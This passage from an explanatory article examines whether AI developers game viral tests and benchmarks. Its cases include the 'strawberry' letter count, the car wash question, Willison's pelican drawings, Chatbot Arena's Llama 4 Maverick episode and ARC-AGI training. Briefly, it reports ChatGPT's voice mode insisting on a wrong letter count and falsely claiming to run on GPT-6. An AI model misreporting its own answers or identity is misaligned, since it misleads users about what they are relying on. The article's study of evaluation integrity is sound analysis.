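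The answers suggest that Gemini had not simply memorized "three" as the number of r's in "strawberry". When one version wrote out its reasoning for "strawberrry", it listed the letters of the correctly spelled word and counted three r's correctly. It seems to have inadvertently corrected the spelling. Another user found that a model gave the right answers for "strawbery" (two) and "strawberrrry" (five), which a model that had only memorized "three" would not have done. A later reply, apparently from someone at Google, thanked the users and said that a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro should resolve the issue. This suggests that developers hear about these failures, but the reply did not explain how Google fixed this one.

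Spelling the word out is a more general remedy because it works for any word the model can spell. The *Primer* recommends asking a model to list the letters of "strawberry" and then count the r's in its list. GPT-4 could do this in 2024, though it usually failed when asked for the count directly. Each letter in a list is normally its own token, so the model can count the r's without having to recall which letters are in "berry".

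Reasoning models can do this without being asked. OpenAI's o1-preview, code-named Strawberry, spelled the word and checked its answer in about 22 seconds. A general reasoning step helps with many tasks besides counting letters, but not with every task or every model. Larni and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B recognized palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it.

A chatbot can also write a short program to count the letters. In an OpenAI forum thread from June 2024, *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, a user got the right answer for "strrawberries" by asking ChatGPT to write and run one in Python. When someone suggested this on the Google forum, another user called it cheating. That complaint is reasonable only if the purpose is to test the model's spelling without a program.

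The remaining remedy is an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a company puts in front of every conversation with its chatbot. Anthropic publishes most of these prompts for its chatbot Claude (Willison, 2024). In May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a passage about counting. When asked to count words, letters or characters, Claude had to think step by step, number each one, and answer only after it had finished. Another instruction required Claude to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before answering, to check whether it was a new variant.

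The strawberry question probably led Anthropic to write the counting instruction, but the instruction applies to any word, so it is not a patch for that one question. The instruction about puzzles works against memorized answers, because it makes the model check whether the question has changed. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, because each line hints at something the model used to do wrong.

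The prompt for Claude 4 no longer included either instruction, but Breunig (2025) found that Claude still got "strawberry" right. He concluded that Anthropic had moved the fix into the model's training by rewarding it for counting step by step. This is plausible, but Claude would also have passed if it had learned the famous answer. Testing it on other words would have shown which explanation was right.

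Of the five remedies, only the memorized answer is specific to "strawberry". A model that reliably used any of the others would also get "cranberry" right.

### Should I walk or drive?

Early in 2026 another question began to circulate. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 or 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Models tended to recommend walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes an answer that gives three reasons to walk and makes an exception only for people with mobility problems. The paper attributes the mistake to salience bias, meaning that models give more weight to the stated distance than to the unstated requirement to bring the car.

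*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested this explanation by changing one part of the question at a time. Six of seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the car wash question. Across three scenarios with this kind of hidden requirement, those six got 9 of 108 prompts right. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18. When the researchers hid or contradicted the distance, every model moved towards driving. Changes to the goal had smaller effects, which did not all go in the same direction.

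The researchers then varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. In both cases the models' preference for driving rose with distance along a curve of the same shape, but the car wash curve was shifted towards driving. The models therefore weighed the need for the car against the distance, when that need should have settled the question at any distance.

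The instructions given with the question also have a large effect. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no instructions, it never recommended driving. Adding facts about the user, such as where the car was parked, raised its success rate to 30%. Telling it to describe the situation and the task before choosing an action raised the rate to 85%, presumably because it then had to write down that the goal was a clean car.

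The follow-up study *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) used similar instructions with the newer Sonnet 4.6. With the instructions alone, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind a commercial product might use, it answered correctly 6 times out of 20 with one and never with the other. Anyone who tries the question once in a chatbot is therefore testing the model together with any instructions the company has added.

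### From "blueberry" to "cranberry"

On April 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry" and pass the car wash test. 9to5Google tried both questions and got correct answers. TechRadar, using GPT-5.5 on the same day, got the right answer for "strawberry" but a recommendation to walk to the car wash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also recommended walking, while Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok pointed out that the car had to come along. Grok added that the question had become a popular test of whether a person or an AI grasps the goal. Its training data or a web search had evidently included discussions of the test, so its correct answer is weak evidence that it could have solved the problem without them.

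The car wash results fit poorly with both outlets' suspicion, based on "cranberry", that OpenAI had hard-coded its answers. If OpenAI had stored an answer, both reporters should have received it, unless the update had not reached everyone or a small difference in wording prevented a match. A model that answers the question correctly only some of the time would also produce one pass and one failure.

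The same goes for "cranberry". Suppose a model counts the letters in any berry's name correctly 80% of the time. If asked about each word once, it will get "strawberry" right and "cranberry" wrong in 16% of cases, even without a patch. 9to5Google got repeated wrong answers, but that may only mean that "cranberry" is difficult for this model. The posts that spread on social media are even weaker evidence, because people share the failures. If a thousand people try different words on a model that is right 95% of the time, about fifty will have a mistake to post.

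Much better evidence came in August 2025, when users noticed soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 that ChatGPT counted three b's in "blueberry". The sociologist Kieran Healy tried several ways of writing the word, including with its letters separated, and got three each time. Since separated letters reach the model as separate tokens, tokenization alone could not explain the mistake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then announced that ChatGPT's router, which passes each question to a stronger or a weaker model, had been broken. Users therefore did not know which model had answered them.

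A blogger avoided the router by putting the questions directly to ten named models. Nine of them, including GPT-5 Chat, answered the strawberry question correctly 100 times out of 100. When he asked about "blueberry" 274 times, most were again right every time, but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong. One of its explanations counted a third b by misspelling the word as "blueberrby".

Chance cannot explain a gap of this size. GPT-5 Chat's perfect record on "strawberry" did not reflect a general ability to count letters in words. The model may have learned the answer from exercises that OpenAI wrote or from the thousands of web pages that discuss the question, and only OpenAI could find out which. "Blueberry" may also have been unusually hard for this model. Testing twenty or thirty other words would have shown whether the model did unusually well on "strawberry" or unusually badly on "blueberry".

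Later reports give mixed evidence that developers patched the answer. Rabe and colleagues wrote that by November 2025 the leading models answered the standard question correctly but still stumbled on made-up and misspelt words. Those examples were selected from attempts to trip the models up, so they do not show how often the models fail. Rabe and colleagues also present some conversations from January 2026 as evidence that developers trained models on the question itself. But in December 2025, Dataconomy (2025) reported that the newer GPT-5.2 was answering two for "strawberry" again, and a company that had fixed the answer in August would presumably have wanted to keep it fixed.

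A case from September 2026 shows how easily people can blame the wrong model. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode insists that "seventeen" has three e's, even after spelling it correctly, and claims to be running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could hand questions over to a more powerful model but had not done so here. The video is therefore not evidence about GPT-6. It is still a fair criticism of the product, because users can't tell which model they are talking to.

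Google DeepMind has since measured how much answers vary. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected failures that people had shared on social media, identified the simple skills involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. They wanted questions that, like viral tests, were easy to explain, easy for people to answer, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. The exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants, and the researchers keep about four fifths of the questions private.

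On a single attempt, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to be right on repeated attempts and on every variant in a family, the same five passed between 80.5% and 92.4% of the families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). Independent errors would explain some of this drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. It is normal for models this good to pass one variant and then fail another, and most of the failures in the exam involved pictures, where nobody suspects a patch for a particular word.

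### Willison's pelican

Willison, who had quoted Claude's instructions, has a viral test of his own. He asks new models to generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. The SVG format describes a picture in code, as a list of shapes with positions and colours, so a model that can only write text can still draw. Willison started the test as a joke, but his pelicans now appear regularly in online discussions of new models, and people often ask him whether companies train their models for the test.

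In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison answers that they would get caught. If a model ever draws an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he will ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and if those are much worse, it will be obvious that the lab trained for the pelican. He adds that the best pelicans still looked awful in November 2025, so any such training was not going well. He jokes that his real plan is to trick several companies into spending vast sums on cheating until he gets a good pelican. He also quotes a denial from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI: "we do not hill climb on svg art". To hill climb is to keep adjusting a model to raise its score on a particular task.

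The ugly pelicans are weak evidence, because a company could train for a hard drawing and still do it badly. The denial covers only one company. The main argument is stronger because it relies on related tests, but it only works if someone runs enough of them to notice a difference. Willison had not done this himself, and in July 2026 he described his own checks as random spot checks and praised a much more careful attempt.

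Dylan Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, paired eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 combinations, including Willison's pelican on a bicycle. He asked seven models from seven companies to draw each combination three times, in nearly the same words that Willison uses, and got 1,008 drawings. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each drawing from one to five on the animal, the vehicle and how well the two went together. The drawing's score was the average of the three ratings.

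Pelicans came sixth among the eight animals and bicycles fifth among the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. These rankings give no sign of special training, but they do not rule it out. A bicycle has many parts that must be connected correctly, while a skateboard is little more than a plank with wheels, so a company might have greatly improved its model's bicycles and the model might still draw better skateboards.

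### Separating a boost from the difficulty of the drawing

To deal with this, Castillo used a regression, a statistical method that explains each score as a sum of several parts and estimates the size of each part. In words, his equation is:

score = the lab's general level + the difficulty of the combination + the lab's pelican boost + the lab's bicycle boost + the lab's extra boost for a pelican on a bicycle + chance

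Each boost applies only to drawings that include its subject. For example, a drawing of a cat on a bicycle can have a bicycle boost but no pelican boost, and a drawing of a cat on a boat has neither.

Suppose the average lab scores 3 for drawing a pelican on a bicycle and 4 for a cat on a boat. A lab that scores 3.5 and 4.5 is half a point better at both, so it is better at drawing in general. A lab that scores 4 and 4 is average at the cat but a full point better at the pelican, as we would expect if it had trained on Willison's prompt. That extra point could come from skill at drawing pelicans, bicycles or this one combination. The lab's drawings of pelicans on other vehicles and other animals on bicycles can show which.

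Castillo found almost no evidence of a boost. The seven pelican boosts lay between -0.11 and +0.14 points, and none was statistically significant. The bicycle boosts ranged from -0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini's boost is not significant after the usual correction for making many comparisons. Chance alone would produce one that large about 2% of the time, which would normally count as significant, but Castillo estimated 21 boosts, three for each lab, and with that many, one is likely to look significant by accident. The largest extra boost for the exact combination of pelican and bicycle was +0.35, for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and chance would produce one that large about 12% of the time.

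He also looked for signs that models had memorized a particular picture. Pelicans on bicycles were the only combination in which every drawing, all 21, faced right. But 81% of all the drawings with bicycles also faced right, as did 78% of all the pelicans and 19 of the 21 herons on bicycles. Models draw these subjects from the side and seem to prefer that direction. The props in the pelican drawings weren't unusual either. Every flamingo on a boat had a sun in the picture, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves, though companies aren't suspected of training models to draw otters.

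### What the experiment could have missed

Castillo puts the average margin of error at about 0.6 points either way, so special training could have raised a lab's score by half a point on a five-point scale without the experiment showing it. The margins are wide because the experiment included only three drawings of the famous combination from each lab. More drawings would have narrowed them, but Castillo had a budget of about $80.

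A single AI judge, Luna, gave all the scores, and Castillo did not check whether it would give the same drawing the same score twice. Luna comes from the same company as one of the contestants, GPT-5.6 Terra. A general preference for that company's style would do no harm, because it would raise the scores of all Terra's drawings equally and the regression would count it as part of the lab's general level. A worse problem would be if Luna could not tell a good pelican from a mediocre one well, because a real improvement might then not show up in the scores. Castillo looked through the drawings himself and saw no lab whose pelicans on bicycles stood out, which is some reassurance.

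The regression also compares each lab with the average of the seven. If all seven had trained on the pelican equally, they would all draw it better, and the regression would treat a pelican on a bicycle as an easier combination than it is. Pelicans on bicycles rank low, so heavy training by every lab is unlikely, but light training by all of them is still possible.

Castillo notes that his method cannot detect a lab that trained on SVG drawings of all kinds, or on animals riding vehicles in general. Such a lab would improve across the whole grid, just as a lab with a better model would. According to Castillo, Google openly works on SVG drawing. Such broad training is domain training, as the term is used for other tests, and Willison's plan to catch cheating by asking for other animals would not detect it either. Like letter-counting exercises, it would mislead only people who took success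 on the test as a sign of broader intelligence.

### A screenshot and a grid

The accusation about "cranberry" and Castillo's experiment both rest on sibling tests, but Castillo's were much more rigorous. The people who tested ChatGPT in April 2026 could try words until one failed, usually asked only a few times, and did not know how hard "cranberry" had been for the model before the update. Castillo gave every model the same 48 prompts, repeated each one, and used the other labs and the other drawings to estimate how good the pelican should have been. A few screenshots can easily suggest a patch where there is none, while Castillo's experiment is more likely to miss a small patch because its margins of error are wide.

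Nobody seems to have published a test of the April update that meets the second standard, though one would not be difficult to run. A tester could choose thirty words in advance, including "strawberry", and ask one named version of the model about each word a hundred times. If an older version was still available, the tester could ask it the same questions. An item patch would raise the score for "strawberry" alone. Short answers about single words cost much less than drawings, so the test would probably cost less than the $80 that Castillo spent on his pelicans.

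## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: optimizing for what voters prefer

Developers can prepare a model for "strawberry" or for Willison's pelican because the questions are well known. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own questions, so developers have no short list of answers to fix. The research organization LMSYS opened the site in 2023, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. Its leaderboard became one of the most widely cited rankings of chatbots, which gave developers a strong reason to find out what its visitors like.

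*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voting screen. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models side by side, labelled only Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking the better answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors don't have to check whether the answer they prefer is correct, and many questions have no correct answer.

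### From votes to ratings

Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for estimating strength from contests between pairs. It assigns each model i a positive number π<sub>i</sub> for its strength, and the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>)

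The site calculates the model strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model rated 1,400 is 10<sup>100/400</sup>, or about 1.78, times as strong as one rated 1,300, so ignoring ties, it should win 1.78 / (1.78 + 1), or 64%, of their contests. A 20-point lead means winning only 53%, so when many models have similar ratings, one can rank several places above another even though voters barely prefer it.

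### The two Mavericks

In early April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then found in the small print that Meta had "optimized" this version "for conversationality". It was not the same version of Maverick that people could download.

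LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than other models' and often contained emojis. In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI, someone asked what time it was, and Maverick replied with bold text, emojis and several bulleted options, but not the time.

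The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* noted that this put it behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the ranking probably made the model look worse than it was. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Decoder pointed out that even the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below an older Qwen model on LMArena. The downloadable Maverick may have been a fairly good model whose manner did not appeal to voters.

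A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules, but LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized to suit human preferences, and announced that it would change the rules. Willison had been impressed by the second-place ranking, but said the score was worthless to him because he could not use the model that had earned it.

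Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at the company, denied it and blamed the uneven results on early technical problems with running the models. His denial doesn't address the Arena result, because a developer can train a model to be chatty without seeing any test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which also reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

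### Taking style out of the score

The site's operators already knew that style affected votes. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, a calculation that estimates how much of a model's rating comes from the look of its answers. In words, the ordinary Bradley-Terry calculation fits this equation to the votes:

log of the odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

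Style control adds four terms to the right-hand side, for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the calculation attributes those wins to length instead of to the models. Castillo used the same idea to separate a lab's skill at drawing pelicans from how hard pelicans are to draw.

The calculation divides each difference between the two answers by their combined total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal in length (20/1,020, or 0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (20/60, or 0.33).

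Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. With that coefficient, an answer that is one standard deviation longer (a typical difference) has a 56% chance of beating an answer from an equally strong model. This advantage is modest in a single contest, but a model that has it every time gains about 43 rating points.

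With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first, so its position did not depend on these four features.

The adjustment can remove too much or too little. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may go together, for example when an answer to a reasoning question explains each step. Adjusting for length then removes some of the credit for a good explanation. The adjustment can remove too little because its four features leave out tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional expression to the calculation.

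With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting did not explain most of the gap between it and the downloadable version. Voters may have preferred its friendliness, which style control did not measure at the time, or its answers may also have been better in substance.

A developer can exploit such preferences without meaning to. Many companies train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *From Lists to Emojis* found that these models often favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that a significant bias could result even when biased data made up less than 1% of the training data. A chatbot trained to score well with such a model will learn to use the same formatting.

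### Private tests and unequal data

Three weeks after the Llama 4 release, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a much broader criticism of the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which analysed about two million contests involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They started the study because the site seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models to voters less often than its rivals.

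Chatbot Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see how they scored, and publish only the score of the version they released. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. They identified the makers of the anonymous models by asking the models who had made them, which is not completely reliable.

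Large companies also got more data from the site. Whenever a model takes part in a contest, its developer can collect the visitor's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in as many as 34% of contests, while the highest daily share for a model from the startup Reka was 3.3%.

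Old prompts help predict new ones because visitors reuse some of them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates. The paper suggests that the site's technically minded visitors ask an unusually large number of puzzles, including how many r's are in "strawberry".

To find out how much this data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of training data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answers were better than those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

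| Share of training material from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as one would expect from domain training. However, such a test is a poor check of whether the models got better at answering open questions, since a model can learn to explain things more helpfully without learning more facts. Open questions from other websites would have been a more informative test.

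### The best of 27 equal models

Private testing can raise a published score even if all the variants are equally good. A rating based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so a developer that tests many variants and publishes the highest rating will usually publish one of the luckiest.

Suppose Meta's 27 variants were all equally good, and the random error in their ratings followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. Each variant would have about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true strength. The chance that all 27 would stay below that level is 0.977<sup>27</sup>, or about 54%, so there is a 46% chance that at least one would exceed it. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings would be almost exactly two standard deviations too high.

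To convert this into rating points, we need to estimate the standard deviation. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which were rated 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about ±20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points. The best of 27 equal variants would then be rated about 20 points too high on average, enough to make an evenly matched model appear to win 53% of the time. The best of two would be rated only about 6 points too high.

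A bonus of 20 points can move a model up several places. Four other models ranked between Cohere's two identical copies. But this kind of luck is unlikely to explain a gap of thirty places, so the experimental Maverick must have succeeded mainly because voters preferred its answers.

### The operators' reply

The site's operators disputed most of the paper. The table lists the main points from LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

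| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can raise a score by 100 points | The effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades as new votes come in |
| Identical models received different scores | The margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
| Large companies received special treatment | Any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and Cohere tested nine in 2025 |
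| The policy on private testing was secret | The site published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 |
| Open models have only 8.8% of the leaderboard | The figure is 40.9% if it includes models with downloadable weights, such as Llama |
| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes |
| The site shows some companies' models more often | It shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience |

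The disagreement about open models is mostly about which models count as open. In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues apply the 8.9% figure only to fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

The reply about equal treatment is less convincing. In the same response, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants. The March 2024 policy was evidently unclear about this, and a developer who did not know about the option could not use it.

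The operators are right that the training experiment did not measure votes. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its model rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's own, but that correlation might weaken once a developer trains for the test, as Goodhart's law would suggest. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, but it does not show how many rating points a developer would gain.

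The dispute over how much private testing raises scores is partly about which effect to count. The paper's figures are inconsistent, since its summary gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants and its main text gives about 50 for twenty. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. They argue that only the luck is an error, because helping a developer find its best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

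Suppose that in the earlier calculation the 27 variants also differ in true strength, with a standard deviation of 20 points, while luck still adds a standard deviation of 10. The combined standard deviation is about 22 points, so the highest measured rating will be about 45 points above the variants' average. Of that gap, about 36 points are a real difference in how much voters like the variant, and 9 are luck.

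The operators' figure of 11 points is an estimate of the luck alone. The best of 50 equal variants should score 2.25 standard deviations too high, so 11 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5, half of that estimated from the Cohere models' margins. The two standard deviations are compatible, because four times as many votes would halve the standard deviation. The operators are also right that the luck disappears as people vote on the released model, but a company gets most of its publicity on launch day, when the lucky score is still on the leaderboard.

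The real 36 points would remain. Whether they are a distortion depends on why voters preferred that variant. Private testing helped the developer release a better product if the variant's answers were more accurate, but if they were merely longer and more cheerful, it helped the developer release the variant whose style voters liked most.

### Contractors and the rules in 2026

Developers can also pay people to create training material for a particular leaderboard. According to AI CERTs, Business Insider reported in July 2025 that contractors had worked on projects meant to raise the rank of xAI's Grok 3 on a coding leaderboard. They allegedly used a platform owned by Scale AI to supply prompts that resembled the tasks on WebDev Arena. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that visitors to that leaderboard ask for a website and vote on which of two models made the better one.

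LMArena's chief executive defended such projects as a normal part of developing a model. If the exercises taught Grok to build better websites of many kinds, they helped its users as well as its ranking. It might instead have learned to make pages that look good in a quick comparison but are no better to use. Testing it on websites that people have to maintain for several months would help distinguish these possibilities.

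The site has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires developers who want a model's score listed before its public release to confirm in writing that they will release the same model Arena tested. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest the model. Developers must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days. These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard unless Meta had released it.

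According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since September 2025 the site has also labelled the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. It limits how often very common prompts can count. Since June 2026, it has ranked models on longer tasks by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the model to try again. These actions depend less on first impressions than votes do, though developers could learn to encourage downloads too.

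Arena has kept other practices that Singh and colleagues criticized. It still lets developers test several private variants and sends them the results and conversations without publishing either. The researchers had wanted the site to publish every score and limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. According to its *FAQ*, Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers, among others, so the companies it ranks are also potential customers.

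### Is it wrong to please the voters?

Most people use a chatbot to get answers they like, so a developer that makes its model more likeable has arguably made it better. If so, an Arena rating measures what it should. A chapter on style in a textbook published by Manning argues that a more enjoyable model is "delivered value", and notes that Llama 3 did very well on Chatbot Arena, reportedly because people found its personality more fun.

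The argument is strong when people want conversation, jokes or help with a letter, but weaker when they want facts they cannot easily check. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Those evaluators did not know how the errors would affect them, and someone who acted on a wrong answer might later wish they had chosen the short one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) similarly argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is on typical questions rather than how well it does on long tasks with real consequences.

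Voters also respond to substance. Longer answers have an advantage, but it is too small to put a model at the top by itself, and the leader in 2024 stayed first when style control removed that advantage. The leaderboard is reasonable evidence of which chatbot people will enjoy using, but weaker evidence of which one is most often right.

The defence is weak in Meta's case. Even if the experimental Maverick's friendly manner was valuable, the people who downloaded Llama 4 did not receive it.

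## ARC-AGI: a critic's test designed to resist preparation

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own questions, but developers can still learn what kind of answer visitors like. François Chollet wanted a test that developers could not prepare for even if they knew what kind of question it contained. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the paper in which he distinguished skill from intelligence.

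AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which now runs the tests and defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### Coloured grids

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 cells on a side, in up to ten colours. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. The test taker has to work out the rule from the pairs and apply it to a new grid. People see coloured squares, while a language model receives rows of digits, each digit standing for a colour.

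Chollet gave every puzzle its own rule, so a system gains nothing by memorizing the answers to old ones. Each puzzle also gives only a handful of examples, too few for the usual machine learning methods, which look for patterns in thousands or millions of cases. The rules rely only on ideas people have from early childhood, for example, that objects hold together and that one thing can be inside another.

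Official scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private. If all the puzzles were public, a developer could store every answer, as Block's imaginary machine does. If the private puzzles used the same rules as the public ones, a developer could write a small program for each rule.

The design resisted preparation well for five years. In the first public contest, in 2020, the winner among 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the winning program as a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Language models did even worse, with OpenAI's GPT-4o scoring only about 5% in 2024.

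### o3 and the public training puzzles

On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had solved 75.7% of a private set of tasks within the leaderboard's spending limit. With 172 times as much computing power, it solved 87.5%. ARC Prize later described o1 and o3 as the first systems based on language models to show any fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems without a practised method.

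OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on about three quarters of the 400 public training puzzles. Chollet had published them for this purpose, so OpenAI broke no rule, but the training exposed o3 to the test's format. ARC Prize said at the time that it had not tested a version without this training, so it did not know how much the training had helped.

Training on ARC puzzles probably helped o3 somewhat. In the 2024 contest, systems built specifically for ARC reached 53.5% on the private set. They used test-time training, in which a model continues to learn from a puzzle's example pairs before it answers. But the public puzzles had been online since 2019, and GPT-4o still did badly. The 300 training puzzles each have a different rule, so they can't supply the answers to new ones. Most of o3's improvement therefore probably came from its reasoning, which the training helped it apply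 to grids.

### A colour code that the prompt never mentioned

In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grid but has rules with several steps. An average puzzle takes people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. Later that year, while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize found the digit 3 described as green and the digit 6 as magenta in the model's reasoning. ARC assigns those colours to those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize (2025) took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material.

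The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because no general convention makes 6 magenta. In computer terminals, for instance, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. But a model could have learned ARC's colours from ordinary web pages about the puzzles, and knowing them doesn't help solve a puzzle, since the rule is the same whatever the colours are called. The remark is good evidence that Gemini recognized the type of test, but much weaker evidence that Google deliberately trained it for ARC or that it would have scored lower without this familiarity. ARC Prize believed that familiarity was inflating scores "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", and was not sure by how much.

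### How lookalikes can defeat a private set

A developer can prepare for private puzzles without seeing any of them. ARC Prize describes a simple method:

1. The developer asks a model to invent new puzzles like the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the answers, which is easy because a grid is either exactly right or wrong.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then starts again with the improved model.

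Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles with the kinds of rules the designers like. With enough of them, most private puzzles will closely resemble ones the model has already practised, so it will rarely have to work out anything new. Giving each puzzle a unique rule does not prevent this form of domain training.

Some contestants have openly trained their models on synthetic puzzles. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest by combining such puzzles with test-time training on a fairly small model, scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private set. ARC Prize believes that the leading companies have also trained their models heavily on puzzles of this kind, but only the companies know whether they have.

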